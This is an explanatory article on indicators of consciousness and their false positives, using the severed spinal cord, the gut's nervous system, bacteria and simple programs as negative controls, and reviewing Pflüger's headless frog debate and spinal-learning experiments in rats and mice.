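# Indicators of consciousness in systems thought non-conscious: the spinal cord, the gut's nervous system, slime moulds, bacteria and simple programs

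## Indicators of consciousness and how they can be tested

An indicator of consciousness is an observable feature, such as guarding a wound or learning from an injury, that researchers take as evidence that a system has subjective experience. A system is conscious in this sense, which philosophers also call "phenomenal consciousness", if there is something it is like to be that system. Sentience is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Researchers use indicators to investigate which animals are conscious, and have lately applied them to AI systems. Many of the same features appear in systems that most people take to have no experience, such as a spinal cord cut off from the brain, the gut's nervous system, slime moulds, bacteria and short computer programs. If those systems really lack experience, the features cannot establish consciousness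 by themselves, and it is unclear how strongly they support consciousness in animals.

### Why researchers rely on indicators

Nobody can observe another being's experience directly. Adult humans can describe theirs, and much of consciousness science relies on these reports, but they are less reliable than they seem. *The Measurement Problem of Consciousness* (Browning and Veit, 2020) points out that people often report being aware of things whose details they cannot give, and that they may invent an account of what they felt or fail to recall an experience they had. Octopuses and newborn babies cannot give verbal reports, so researchers must use their behaviour and bodies to infer whether they have experiences.

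People usually infer that others are conscious by analogy with themselves. Luke Muehlhauser gives an everyday example in the *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, which he wrote for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and updated in January 2018. He believes that his mother is conscious because she talks about consciousness as he does, reacts to things as he does, and has a brain almost identical to his in form, function and evolutionary history. The analogy grows weaker as he considers a chimpanzee, then a pig, then a fish.

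Even a long list of resemblances may be irrelevant to whether a system is conscious. Muehlhauser illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Gary Varner. Turkeys and cattle are both warm-blooded, have limited stereoscopic vision and are eaten by humans, but nobody should conclude that cattle probably hatch from eggs because turkeys do. Biologists know which resemblances to ignore here because they understand how birds and mammals reproduce, but there is no agreed theory of consciousness to show which resemblances matter. *Babies, bees and bots*, an essay by a consciousness researcher in The Transmitter, mentions a selective review from 2022 that listed 22 neurobiological theories, which conflict even on which systems are conscious. The theories are also based mostly on data from adult humans, so it is hard to tell which of the features they identify matter for consciousness everywhere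 and which matter only in people. Researchers can use indicators without waiting for an agreed theory. The essay compares indicators to a detective's clues, since one proves little but several of different types may together make a convincing case.

Indicators fall into three broad kinds. Behavioural indicators are things a system does, such as licking or guarding an injured limb. Anatomical indicators are features of a body's structure. A common example is the neocortex, the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain. Theory-derived indicators come from a scientific account of how consciousness arises. Global workspace theory, for instance, holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once, so a shared workspace of this type is an indicator on that theory. In 2023 Butlin, Long and colleagues drew 14 computational indicators from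 five families of theory and checked AI systems against them, as *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) recounts.

Particular indicators of consciousness are open to doubt. Intelligent use of language is among the most trusted signs of consciousness in humans, yet few people treat a chatbot's fluency as evidence that it has experiences. Muehlhauser reviewed the view that consciousness requires a cortex and found the case for it unconvincing. Some of the evidence against that view comes from children with hydranencephaly, a condition in which fluid replaces almost all of the cerebral hemispheres. These children smile, laugh and fuss, and in a survey of 108 of their caregivers, 94% thought the child could feel pain. This evidence is inconclusive because the children cannot report what they feel and typically keep small portions of cortex.

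### Injury, learning and evidence

Nociception is the detection of harmful stimuli and the response to them. In animals with nerves, it begins at nociceptors, nerve endings that react to heat, pressure or chemicals strong enough to damage tissue, and it can make a limb jerk away. Pain is the felt experience that often, but not always, accompanies nociception. As a teenager, Muehlhauser would sometimes twist an ankle while chasing a basketball and notice only when the play ended, perhaps five seconds later, in a sudden rush of pain. His nervous system was already processing the injury during those five seconds, as far as he knows without any feeling. A withdrawal reflex is therefore evidence of nociception, but inferring pain from it requires a further argument.

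Habituation is a learned decline in response to a repeated harmless stimulus. Someone who moves next to a railway line, for example, soon stops being startled by the trains. Experimenters have to rule out tired muscles and dulled receptors as the cause, often by checking that the response returns when they present a different stimulus.

Associative learning can be Pavlovian or instrumental. In Pavlovian learning, also called classical conditioning, one event comes to predict another. For example, after a tone has repeatedly preceded a puff of air to the eye, the tone alone makes the subject blink. Instrumental learning links an action with its consequence, as when a rat presses a lever more often because pressing brings food. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, who study the evolution of consciousness, propose a more demanding ability, unlimited associative learning, as a sign of consciousness,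 but only in evolved animals. An animal with this ability can combine several sensory features or actions into a new compound, attach a value to the compound and use it as the basis for further learning. Ginsburg and Jablonka accept that a machine could have this ability without any experience.

A false positive occurs when an indicator is present in a system that lacks consciousness. To look for false positives, researchers need a negative control, a system they assume lacks consciousness and in which a good indicator should not appear. Medical laboratories similarly try a new test on blood from people who do not have the disease.

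How far false positives damage an indicator depends on how common they are. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this: it is how much more often the indicator occurs in conscious systems than in non-conscious ones. Koch (2026), in *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*, writes the rule for AI systems, but it has the same form for any system. Let C stand for the system being conscious and I for the presence of the indicator. Then

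$$\frac{P(C \mid I)}{P(\neg C \mid I)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\neg C)} \times \frac{P(I \mid C)}{P(I \mid \neg C)}$$

The left side gives the odds that the system is conscious after someone has observed the indicator. The first fraction on the right gives the odds beforehand, and the last fraction is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above one raises the odds, and a ratio of one leaves them unchanged. The denominator of the likelihood ratio is the false positive rate, so a feature that occurs in every conscious creature is almost worthless as evidence if it also occurs in almost everything else.

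### The indicator validity problem

To use the formula, a researcher needs some idea of how often an indicator occurs in conscious and in non-conscious systems. She also needs the indicator to be valid, which in measurement theory means that it tracks consciousness itself and not something else that often accompanies it. Researchers ordinarily validate an indicator by measuring both it and its target under varying conditions and checking that they vary together. Browning and Veit argue that this cannot be done for consciousness, and they call the difficulty the indicator validity problem. A researcher may find a proposed indicator in adult humans, whom everyone accepts as conscious, but she must also show that it is absent where consciousness is absent. She could identify such cases only with an indicator that she already knew to be valid.

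The philosopher Matthias Michel had raised the same problem in 2019 and concluded that scientists should remain agnostic about whether fish feel pain. Koch makes a related point about the probabilities people now give for consciousness in AI systems. Probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the cases given a 70% chance turn out to be true. Weather forecasters can check their record against the weather. Nobody can do the same for AI systems, because there is no group of them in which independent evidence shows which are conscious and which are not. The estimates may be coherent and even rational to hold, but nobody has been able to test their calibration. Koch thinks the position is somewhat better for living things, since several kinds of evidence agree on which humans and animals are conscious.

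Researchers have proposed ways to avoid this circularity. Michel argued in 2023 that researchers do not always need a perfect standard, because they can compare methods and contrasts that they partly trust. Tim Bayne and colleagues suggested in 2024 starting with populations about which there is consensus and working outwards to stranger ones, gaining or losing confidence in each test as it agrees or disagrees with the others. Browning and Veit themselves recommend several lines of evidence that rest on independent assumptions. These proposals seem sensible for infants and mammals, but they help less with a slime mould, which is very different from any population about which there is consensus. They also still require contrast cases, and the ones researchers have used come almost entirely from within the human mind.

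### Unconscious and non-conscious

Browning and Veit distinguish "unconscious" from "non-conscious", terms that much of the literature treats as the same. An unconscious process occurs outside awareness in an otherwise conscious being, while a non-conscious system has no experience at all. They argue that most current indicators come from experiments on conscious and unconscious processing in people. Researchers then apply these indicators to a different task, telling conscious beings from non-conscious ones.

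Trace conditioning is one proposed indicator of consciousness. It is Pavlovian learning with a delay between two stimuli, such as a tone and a puff of air, so the learner has to retain something across the gap. People with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region needed for memory, do not learn it. Nor do people with intact brains if the experimenter masks the first stimulus, for instance by presenting it too briefly for them to notice. Some researchers infer that an animal that learns across a gap is probably conscious. But the experiments show only that the unconscious processes of a human brain cannot manage the task under those conditions. Some other kind of system might be able to manage it without consciousness.

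The same limitation affects a more recent indicator, the "global effect", which Tristan Bekinschtein and colleagues at the University of Cambridge developed. A listener hears groups of four tones. When the last tone differs from the others, as in AAAB, the brain produces a surprise response about 300 milliseconds later, even in an unconscious person. When AAAA follows several AAAB groups, it breaks the larger pattern, and the brain seems to respond to that break only in people who are conscious. Researchers have found the effect in three-month-old infants and newborns, and possibly in fetuses past 35 weeks, and many count this as some evidence of early consciousness. The essayist in The Transmitter has also used it this way, but concedes that a response that accompanies consciousness in adults might not do so in infants. According to the same essay, finding the effect in an AI system would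 be little or no evidence of consciousness.

Browning and Veit argue against looking for indicators of consciousness by comparing conscious and unconscious processes in the human brain. They liken this to looking for signs of life by comparing living organisms with dead ones. Dead organisms typically decompose and living ones do not, but treating the absence of decomposition as a sign of life would mean counting rocks as alive. A corpse is a poor guide to lifeless things in general because it has a structure that only a living organism could have built. Unconscious processes in the human brain may be an equally poor guide to non-conscious systems, since they occur in an organ that also supports consciousness.

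The substitution can mislead in either direction. Some tasks may require consciousness in humans only because of the way humans develop. Following Ginsburg and Jablonka, Browning and Veit describe an animal whose search for food begins as an innate, unconscious routine and comes under conscious control as the animal forms memories of different foods. If the original routine then disappears, the animal can no longer find food without consciousness, and testing it would suggest that foraging requires consciousness, even though another creature might forage well with the routine alone.

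The opposite mistake is to conclude that a non-conscious system could do something because a person can do it unconsciously. People drive home on a familiar road and remember nothing of the journey. People on certain sleeping drugs have reportedly driven, shopped, cooked and held conversations. But they first had to learn to drive and cook, and that learning may well have required consciousness. If so, a system that had never been conscious might be unable to do these things, and doing them would still be evidence of consciousness.

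Adding more indicators of the same type does not solve this. If they all assume that unconscious processing resembles non-conscious processing, their agreement gives no further assurance that they track the right thing. Extrapolating beyond humans is a separate problem, even for an indicator validated perfectly in humans. Similar nervous systems and common ancestry give some reason to apply a human indicator to another animal, but that reason is weaker for more distant relatives and absent for machines.

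A non-conscious system outside the human brain would make a better contrast. Browning and Veit use one in passing, when they consider whether motivation could show that a system feels good or bad. They answer that many non-conscious organisms avoid harmful stimuli, such as bacteria that move away from acid. By their own argument, they cannot be certain that bacteria are non-conscious. They assume it, as most people do, and anyone who uses bacteria as a negative control has to assume it too.

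### A challenge from simple systems

Muehlhauser used this sort of counterexample to challenge arguments for animal consciousness in general. He thought they usually consider too few features and too few kinds of system, which lets an author choose a list that favours the conclusion. So he drew up a table of 42 "potentially consciousness-indicating features" with ten columns. Seven columns are for animals, from humans to the common fruit fly. Two more are for the bacterium *E. coli* and the human enteric nervous system, the network of several hundred million neurons in the gut. The remaining column records whether humans sometimes perform the function without awareness. A few of his entries show how the choice of feature changes the result.

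| Feature | Human | Rainbow trout | Fruit fly | *E. coli* | Human enteric nervous system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has nociceptors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Yes? |
| Has neural nociceptors | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes? |
| Has a central nervous system | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | n/a |
| Reports details of conscious experiences to scientists | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The question marks express Muehlhauser's uncertainty. If any detector of harmful stimuli counts as a nociceptor, the bacterium and the gut both tentatively qualify. Requiring that the detector be a nerve cell excludes the bacterium but not the gut. Requiring verbal report avoids these false positives by excluding both, but it also excludes every non-human animal, so it risks missing many that are conscious.

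The table is weak evidence. Muehlhauser left most of its cells blank, generally because he had not looked into them or had found no clear answer. He filled many of the others from a single study that he had not read carefully, and no specialist checked the values. He described the contents as "collected hastily by a non-expert" and said that one can't conclude much about which species are conscious from such an incomplete table.

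For the column on human performance without awareness, Muehlhauser gives an example from the neurologist Antonio Damasio. Damasio was talking with a man who stopped in mid-sentence, his mouth open and his eyes fixed on the wall, and did not answer to his name. After a few seconds the man smacked his lips, drank from a cup of coffee, touched a metal vase, then stood up and walked to the door. When Damasio called him again, he stopped, looked perplexed and said, "What?" He had had an absence seizure, a brief lapse of consciousness in epilepsy, and then an automatism, a stretch of organised behaviour that can follow such a seizure. Muehlhauser wonders whether fish might be continuously "sleepwalking" in a similar way.

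The case suggests that a person can find a cup, grasp it and drink without being aware of doing so. It is weaker evidence about non-conscious systems, since the man had learned to handle cups while conscious. Muehlhauser also allows that apparently unconscious processes may involve experiences the person cannot introspect, so even the man's lack of awareness is uncertain.

Muehlhauser writes that many commonly used indicators of consciousness also occur in biological subsystems that people typically think non-conscious, such as the enteric nervous system and the spinal cord. Many occur in plants, bacteria and other simple organisms. He cites a slime mould that has no neurons but can store memories, pass learned behaviour to others of its species, escape traps and solve mazes. Many also occur in short computer programs, including a small game-playing one that he worked on himself. The programs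 are a particular problem for functionalists, including Muehlhauser, who hold that anything which carries out the right kind of information processing is conscious, whatever it is made of. They cannot dismiss a program merely because it runs on silicon, yet they too usually think that such programs have no experience.

He explains that this happens because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, just as different algorithms can sort the same list, and consciousness may be involved in only some of those mechanisms. A security camera that detects movement can switch on a light, sound an alarm and ring a police station, but most people do not worry about whether it is conscious. False positives are therefore likely for any indicator based only on behaviour. This does not show how common they are, or that an indicator that fails for a camera must also fail for a crab.

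Muehlhauser offered these conclusions as impressions and did not defend them at length. They need checking one system at a time, because the systems differ as negative controls. A severed spinal cord may have a conscious past that could have shaped its abilities, since it developed in an animal with a working brain, whereas a bacterium or a short program has no such past. The feature being tested may also differ between systems. For example, "learning" in a rat may be a different process from "learning" in a slime mould. Someone may also doubt that the systems are non-conscious, and if they are conscious, they are not false positives.

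## The spinal cord cut off from the brain

The spinal cord carries signals between the brain and the body, and nerve cells in its core also organise movements themselves. A cut straight through the cord stops signals from passing between the brain and everything below the cut, but the nerve cells below it survive and stay connected to the skin and muscles of the hind legs. Physiologists have long used animals in this condition to find out what the cord can do alone. They have usually assumed that the cord feels nothing, although some of the first to study it closely concluded that it does feel.

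### Pflüger's frog and Lotze's reply

In 1853 the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger argued in *Die sensorischen Functionen des Rückenmarks der Wirbelthiere* (The Sensory Functions of the Vertebrate Spinal Cord) that the brain is not the only organ of consciousness. His most famous evidence came from headless frogs. *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog* (Klein, 2016) describes the experiment as nineteenth-century textbooks taught it. The experimenter destroys a frog's brain with a needle, leaves most of the spinal cord intact and hangs the animal from a hook. He touches its thigh with paper dipped in acetic acid, and the frog wipes the acid away with a foot. He washes the frog, waits five minutes, amputates the foot it used and applies the acid again. The frog typically wipes with its other foot or, if there is a surface nearby, rubs its thigh against it.

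The English physician Marshall Hall had already proposed that in simpler reactions a stimulus sends a signal into the cord and straight back out to a muscle, without involving the mind. This explains why a leg jerks away from acid. The change of foot is harder to explain this way, because the same stimulus on the same patch of skin now leads to a different movement that achieves the same end. Achieving one end by several means was widely accepted as an indicator of consciousness in Pflüger's time, and attention to the site of an injury is still a common indicator of pain.

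Pflüger nevertheless criticised earlier defenders of a conscious spinal cord for relying on the purposiveness of headless animals, since he thought that something could be purposive in the highest degree without any conscious activity. He was just as critical of opponents who pointed to the regularity of the movements, because they had not shown that conscious activity doesn't follow laws too. His own case rested on the general view that consciousness is a function of central nerve tissue. Disease of the cerebral hemispheres can destroy memory, and pressure on the nerve tissue can abolish consciousness until the pressure is relieved. He reasoned that a separated piece of this tissue should therefore continue to perform the same function.

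He accepted that a kitten whose cord has been cut through at the back has therefore acquired two "souls". He wrote that the front part cries, runs, bites and scratches, while the rear part also feels and wills, though it acts almost only when stimulated. His argument is weakest where it moves from the brain to the cord. Memory loss and loss of consciousness under pressure show that some nerve tissue matters for consciousness, but not that all of it has the same function.

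An older argument against a conscious cord is no stronger. In the eighteenth century Albrecht von Haller pointed out that people with crushed or diseased cords, even at the neck, keep their minds intact for the rest of their lives. This shows that the mind in the head can do without the cord, but leaves open whether the cord has any experience. A patient's report of feeling nothing in his legs doesn't settle the question, because it comes from the brain's side of the injury. Robert Whytt, a Scottish contemporary of Haller's whom Pflüger admired, thought that a part cut off from the brain might keep a simple kind of feeling without any reflective awareness of it.

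The philosopher Hermann Lotze, who had trained in medicine, accepted Pflüger's observations but rejected his conclusion. He suggested that the frog's movements are left over from its life with a brain. Experience could have built up connections in the cord while the frog was whole, and these could later operate mechanically, as practised movements do. The headless frog would then show the effects of an earlier intelligence without having any of its own. Pflüger's supporters could answer that the frog had never before had to clean its thigh after losing a foot. But an intact frog may well have wiped its thigh with either foot at different times, so both movements could already have been available.

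Later work supports part of Lotze's idea. *Metaplasticity and behavior* describes experiments in which researchers repeatedly triggered a stretch reflex in intact animals and gave them food when the reflex was stronger. The reflex grew over many sessions, and after extended training the change persisted even when the cord was cut off from the brain. The brain had done the learning, but the cord retained the result, so an animal's conscious past can affect what its spinal cord does after it is severed.

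Pflüger had allies, among them the English writer George Henry Lewes, and William James still considered the dispute a stalemate in 1890. Klein explains that it lasted because people who kept purposive behaviour as an indicator of consciousness had to count headless animals as conscious, while those who gave it up lost a reason for thinking that consciousness guides human behaviour. People too might then act purposively without their experiences making any difference. Each side could also accommodate every new experiment. In Klein's account, the dispute ended about a decade later because one set of intuitions led to more productive research than the other. That is a good reason for physiologists to treat the cord as a mechanism, but weak evidence about whether the frog feels the acid.

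Purposive behaviour can still be a good indicator of consciousness even if one headless frog shows it without being conscious. Klein compares an indicator to a library catalogue card, which is a good sign that a book is on the shelf even if the card sometimes stays in the catalogue when the book is on loan.

In 1980 Fukson, Berkinblit and Feldman showed in *Science* that the frog's wiping is more sophisticated than Pflüger's experiment had revealed. They separated frogs' spinal cords from the brain, then irritated the skin of a forelimb while varying the forelimb's position. The hind leg adjusted its path so that it still reached the irritated spot. Because the same spot on the skin moves with the forelimb, the cord has to combine touch with information about limb position. This bears on proposed indicators that involve combining several senses or keeping track of one's own body.

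### Training a leg after the cut

The frog adjusts its movements, but these experiments don't show that it learns. Lotze's explanation would also be less convincing for an ability that the animal acquired only after its spinal cord was cut. James Grau's laboratory at Texas A&M University has looked for such abilities in rats for decades. The researchers cut the cord at the second thoracic vertebra, high in the back, and begin training the next day. The rat keeps its brain and the use of its front legs and is presumably still conscious, so only the part of its nervous system below the cut could serve as a negative control.

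In *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation*, Grau, Huie and colleagues (2012) describe the training, which they adapted from an experiment on insects.

1. A rat rests in a tube with its hind legs hanging free. A wire on one paw touches a salt solution whenever the leg drops, which completes a circuit and tells a computer that the leg is down.
2. For one rat, the "master", the computer then shocks a muscle at the front of the lower leg. The shock makes the leg flex, the wire leaves the solution and the shock stops.
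3. A second rat, the "yoked" animal, gets a shock whenever the master does and for just as long, whatever the position of its own leg.
4. A third rat spends the same time in the apparatus without shocks.
5. Afterwards the researchers test all three under the master's rule, so that each rat gets a shock only when its own leg drops.

Comparing master and yoked rats is meant to separate the effect of the shocks from the effect of the rule linking them to leg position. If both rats receive identical shocks and only the master changes its behaviour, the change must depend on the relation between leg position and shock, which is the defining feature of instrumental learning.

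Researchers had tried the method on rats in the 1970s and reported learning, but Russell Church and a colleague, Lerner, found a flaw. Suppose two mechanical legs jerk up when shocked and then fall at slightly varying speeds. In about half the trials, the yoked leg reaches the solution first and stays there until the master leg also reaches it, which sets off a shock for both. The master leg always sets off the shock as soon as it reaches the solution, so it spends less time there even though neither leg has learned anything.

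Grau's laboratory answered this objection by measuring how long each flexion lasts. The researchers divide a 30-minute session into minutes and calculate, for each minute *i*,

$$\text{flexion duration}_i = \frac{60\ \text{s} - \text{time in solution}_i}{\text{number of flexions}_i + 1}$$

For example, if a leg spends 4 seconds of a minute in the solution and lifts 27 times, its score is 56 divided by 28, or 2 seconds. If it later spends 2 seconds in the solution and lifts three times, the score rises to 14.5 seconds. A mechanical master leg would not improve in this way, because it would lift more often than the yoked leg, which if anything would make its flexions shorter.

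| Group | During training | In the later test under the master's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Master | Holds the leg up for longer and longer | Learns again, somewhat faster than untrained rats |
| Yoked | Shows no increase in flexion duration | Fails to learn |
| Unshocked | No shocks | Learns as a new master rat does |

When the shock was weak, the response soon habituated. When it was very intense, the master rats did behave like Church's machine, so his objection was right for some conditions. *Maladaptive spinal plasticity opposes spinal learning and recovery in spinal cord injury* reports that Jindrich and colleagues have also found lasting benefits from this kind of training.

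Grau and his colleagues also weakened the link between the leg's position and the shock by making the shock start and stop a fixed time after the leg moved. A delay of 100 milliseconds was enough to prevent learning. They then delayed only the start or only the end. Delaying the end made no difference, but delaying the start disrupted learning, so the shock must begin when the leg reaches a certain position. In learning theory, this is punishment for lowering the leg rather than escape from a shock that is already on. Grau and colleagues speculate that learning to escape may need a brain. The distinction matters for animal sentience because people often describe learned escape as an effort to end something unpleasant, and without the timing tests the rats' behaviour would look like such an effort.

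### The effects of uncontrollable shock

The yoked rats' failure surprised the researchers, who had expected them to learn like animals that had never been shocked. The yoked rats were strong enough to respond, since they lifted their legs more often during the test than the other groups did. This exposed them to the rule repeatedly, but they never began to hold the leg up for longer.

To study this deficit, the laboratory replaced the yoking with a computer program that gives brief shocks about two seconds apart on average. Six minutes of shocks, roughly 180 in total, blocked learning for up to 48 hours. A leg also failed to learn after shocks to the other leg or the tail. The researchers then cut the main nerve of the leg before shocking it, or temporarily blocked activity in the cord with a local anaesthetic. Neither group of rats developed the deficit, so it must arise in the cord and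 not in a tired muscle. *Central nociceptive sensitization vs. spinal cord training* reports that in rats with bruised cords, uncontrollable shock worsened the recovery of movement for more than six weeks.

Grau's laboratory compares the deficit to learned helplessness, in which an intact animal that receives shocks it cannot control later fails to avoid shocks it could control. Psychologists have often treated helplessness as a model of depression, so a similar deficit in an isolated cord is relevant to indicators that involve a lasting, mood-like change after harm. The two effects also share some details. If the rats first receive controllable shocks, uncontrollable ones no longer cause the deficit. Drugs that block opioid receptors restore learning when the rats receive them before the test. The uncontrollable shocks also make the hind paws more sensitive to touch, much as an injury does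 in an intact animal.

However, the mechanism may not resemble giving up. Grau's group has proposed that uncontrollable shocks leave the cord's pain circuits so excitable that they have little capacity for further change. This would explain why the deficit spreads to the other leg without assuming any expectation that responding is useless. Not every long or strong shock produces the deficit. Six minutes of continuous shock to the tail dulled the rats' reaction to heat but did not impair learning, and even protected against the effect of intermittent shocks.

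Grau and colleagues write that rats in these experiments perceive no pain, because the operation has cut the fibres that carry signals up to the brain. This is good reason to think that the brain registers no pain from the leg. It rules out pain in the cord only if the cord cannot feel pain by itself, a claim Pflüger denied. The researchers assume the absence of feeling from the start, so their results cannot also prove it.

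### Pavlovian learning and timing

Associative learning appears on most lists of indicators for animals, and the isolated cord also shows it in a standard Pavlovian test. *A Neural-Functionalist Approach to Learning* (Grau and Joynes, 2005) describes an experiment that measured how quickly rats with severed cords flick their tails away from heat, a reflex that slows when something dampens nociception. The experimenters gave one hind leg a mild ten-second shock and added a strong shock to the tail in the last two seconds. The other hind leg got only the mild shock. An hour after 30 presentations of each, the mild shock to the first leg delayed the tail flick more than the same shock to the second leg. The difference disappeared as the experimenters repeated the leg shock without the tail shock, as Pavlovian responses usually do.

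The rats also learned less about a leg shock that they had already experienced many times on its own, and less about a weak signal that arrived together with a stronger one. Psychologists have traditionally attributed both effects in intact animals to attention, another proposed indicator of consciousness. In earlier experiments on a different reflex, when weak stimulation of one leg nerve came just before strong stimulation of another, the weak stimulus alone later produced a larger flexion. The reverse order had no such effect.

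Grau and Joynes doubt, however, that the rats linked the leg shock to the tail shock. A mild leg shock slows the tail flick even before training, and this effect weakens with repetition, or habituates. The tail shock might simply prevent that habituation. If so, the trained signal should work no better than a new one, which is what they found. In further tests, they ran five times as many trials and, separately, made the gaps between trials five times as long. Either change normally strengthens an association, but here each eliminated the difference between the legs. More trials did so because even the protected response eventually habituated, and longer gaps did so because the unprotected response habituated less.

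The rats therefore met the usual definition of Pavlovian learning, apparently without learning that one event goes with another. An experiment that only compared the effects of paired and unpaired signals would have missed this. Many studies that attribute associative learning to simple animals use much the same comparison, so researchers who treat such learning as an indicator of consciousness have to decide whether the behavioural result is enough or whether the animal must form a new association.

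The effect of the shocks also depended on their timing. Rats that received 180 shocks developed the learning deficit whether the shocks came at regular or irregular intervals. After 900 shocks, only the rats that received them at irregular intervals had the deficit. A long regular series also protected rats from the deficit when they received irregular shocks the next day. The number of shocks and the average gap were the same in both patterns, so the circuits in the cord must respond differently to regular and irregular timing.

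The researchers then left out half the shocks at random. The regular series still had its protective effect if the remaining shocks kept to the original beat, but not if the beat shifted after each gap. The number of shocks alone did not explain the effect, since 360 shocks spread over the longer period worked and 360 without omissions did not. An ability to detect a rhythm despite missing beats would be relevant to indicators that involve prediction or a sense of time.

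The researchers favour a simpler explanation. The upper lumbar part of the cord contains a circuit that produces the alternating rhythm of walking, and regular shocks may set this circuit going. Like a child's swing being pushed, the circuit could then keep its rhythm if a shock is missed, but not if shocks start coming at the wrong moment. When the researchers made a second cut, between this circuit and the lower part of the cord needed for learning to hold up the leg, a long regular series of shocks no longer helped and instead produced the deficit.

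### The neurons behind the learning

By the early 2020s it was fairly clear that an isolated cord could change with training, but nobody knew which neurons were responsible. Lavaud, Bichara and colleagues searched for them in mice in *Two inhibitory neuronal classes govern acquisition and recall of spinal sensorimotor adaptation* (2024). Aya Takeoka, now at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, led the study with colleagues at Neuro-Electronics Research Flanders in Leuven.

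The experiment again paired each master mouse with a yoked one. The mice hung with their hind legs free, and the master received electrical stimulation whenever its leg drooped too far. The yoked mouse received the same stimulation at the same moments, regardless of its own leg's position. Within ten minutes the master was keeping its leg up and avoiding the stimulation, while the yoked mouse had not learned to do so. The next day the researchers swapped the roles. The mice that had learned still held their legs up, although the stimulation no longer depended on it, which shows that the effect of ten minutes' training had lasted overnight. In a separate test under the original rule, trained mice reached the safe position faster than on the first day.

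The team then used six strains of mice, each with a different group of spinal neurons disabled. Mice could not learn without a group of inhibitory neurons towards the back of the cord that express the gene *Ptf1a*. Silencing these neurons after the mice had learned did not affect recall. In recordings from awake mice, the same neurons became more active during learning and stayed more active afterwards (Bichara 2024, *Two distinct inhibitory neuronal classes govern acquisition and recall*). These neurons seem to filter signals from the skin and muscles so that those connected with the leg's position stand out.

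Recall depended on other inhibitory neurons, towards the front of the cord, that express the gene *En1*. They include the Renshaw cells, which regulate the neurons that drive muscles. When the researchers silenced the *En1* neurons the day after training, the mice behaved as if they had never learned. Exciting the same neurons made the learned position return 80% faster. *Wired to learn and remember* (2024), a press release from VIB, one of the institutes behind the Leuven laboratory, compares the two groups of neurons to runners in a relay race.

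This is better evidence of learning than a change in behaviour alone, because the researchers could disrupt acquisition and recall separately. It bears on instrumental learning and memory as indicators, but is not direct evidence about feeling. RIKEN's announcement describes the cord as associating an "unpleasant feeling" with the position of the leg, but the team observed an association between the position and electrical stimulation. That gives someone who doubts that the cord has feelings no reason to change their mind.

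Other neurons in the cord contribute to relearning how to walk. Cats with severed cords drag their hind legs at first when researchers support them over a moving treadmill. After weeks of training, the legs step again and adjust to the belt's speed. If an obstacle repeatedly strikes the paw at the same point in the step, the leg begins to lift higher and keeps doing so for several steps after the obstacle is gone. According to *Spinal microcircuits comprising dI3 interneurons are necessary for motor functional recovery*, mice need a type of neuron called dI3 to regain stepping after such an injury. In August 2026, St. Jude Children's Research Hospital announced a catalogue of one class of spinal neurons in *Single-cell atlas reveals how spinal neurons help coordinate walking*. The catalogue includes a small subgroup associated with walking speed, but the work concerns movement, not learning.

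### Whether an isolated cord learns in the full sense

Some psychologists have argued that real associative learning creates a new link between unrelated events, as when a tone comes to make an animal blink. The rats don't meet this standard, because a shock to the leg already makes it flex, and training changes only when it flexes and for how long. Grau and colleagues suggest that the position of the leg acts as a Pavlovian signal. That position repeatedly coincides with the start of a shock, so it comes to produce a flexion itself, which slows the leg as it falls. They think few critics would object to spinal learning in this form.

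The researchers in Grau's laboratory also accept limits on what they have shown. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner reserved the word "operant" for behaviour so flexible that an experimenter can strengthen almost any action with many different rewards. An intact rat will learn to press a bar or pull a chain, for food or for water. Grau's laboratory cannot use the same shock to teach a severed cord to extend the leg instead of flexing it, or replace the shock with something else. The leg flexing is instrumental because it depends on its consequence, but it is not operant.

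Some would therefore dismiss the spinal cord's learning, but Grau replies that most learning in the laboratory is impure in the same way. The signals used to teach rats fear usually cause a little freezing before any training, and even the tone in blink experiments slightly tends to produce a blink. Evolution also restricts what whole animals can learn. Rats readily link a taste with illness and a light with a shock, but not a taste with a shock or a light with illness. This is a fair argument against a sharp distinction between the brain's learning and the spinal cord's, but there is still a large difference in degree between a rat that presses a bar and a leg that can learn one thing.

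In 2020 researchers from the same laboratory trained rats for half an hour, then anaesthetised the cord, cut the nerve to the leg or removed the relevant stretch of cord. The leg stayed flexed. Learning had required the cord, but by then the change persisted at the junction between nerve and muscle. Stimulating the nerve and muscle together could also produce a similar change without the cord. These results do not contradict the mouse study, which tested recall a day later, but they show that a lasting, useful change in behaviour can be stored in a place that hardly anyone would think capable of experience.

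The other finding is that the injury changes the cord as well as isolating it from the brain. In a healthy adult, the chemical messenger GABA inhibits spinal neurons and keeps their connections stable. A severed cord loses much of this inhibition, and when the researchers restored it with a drug, rats with severed cords failed to learn. An intact cord may therefore change far less readily. Grau's group replies that reduced inhibition may be necessary for learning in the brain as well.

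Philosophers have asked whether any of this amounts to cognition. Colin Allen, Grau and Mary Meagher used the rat experiments to examine the lower limit of cognition. In *Retiring the "Cinderella view"*, Facchin, Viola and Zanin credit them with analysing the cord's role in some cognitive processes, but go further, arguing that the cord is part of the machinery of cognition. Their title refers to the view that the cord is a mere cable with a few reflexes attached. They appeal to a principle from the philosophy of extended minds. Roughly, a process that would count as cognitive inside the head should also count if it happens elsewhere.

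Much of Facchin and colleagues' evidence comes from people. Most people get faster at pressing keys when the order repeats, even if they don't notice the repetition, but a group of paraplegic patients did not. When Vahdat and colleagues scanned healthy volunteers learning a sequence of finger movements, activity in the cord accounted for 24% of the variation in the signal, and 81% of the spinal activity was unrelated to activity in the brain. The patients' results are harder to interpret, since long immobility can change the brain. Facchin and colleagues reply that some of the deficits also affect judgements about reaching with the arms, which paraplegia does not impair.

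Their claim is about a cord and a brain working together, so it could be true even if a severed cord has no cognition of its own. It is also about cognition, not consciousness. Much human learning takes place outside awareness, including the volunteers' learning of the finger sequences, so someone could agree that the cord is cognitive and still use it as a negative control.

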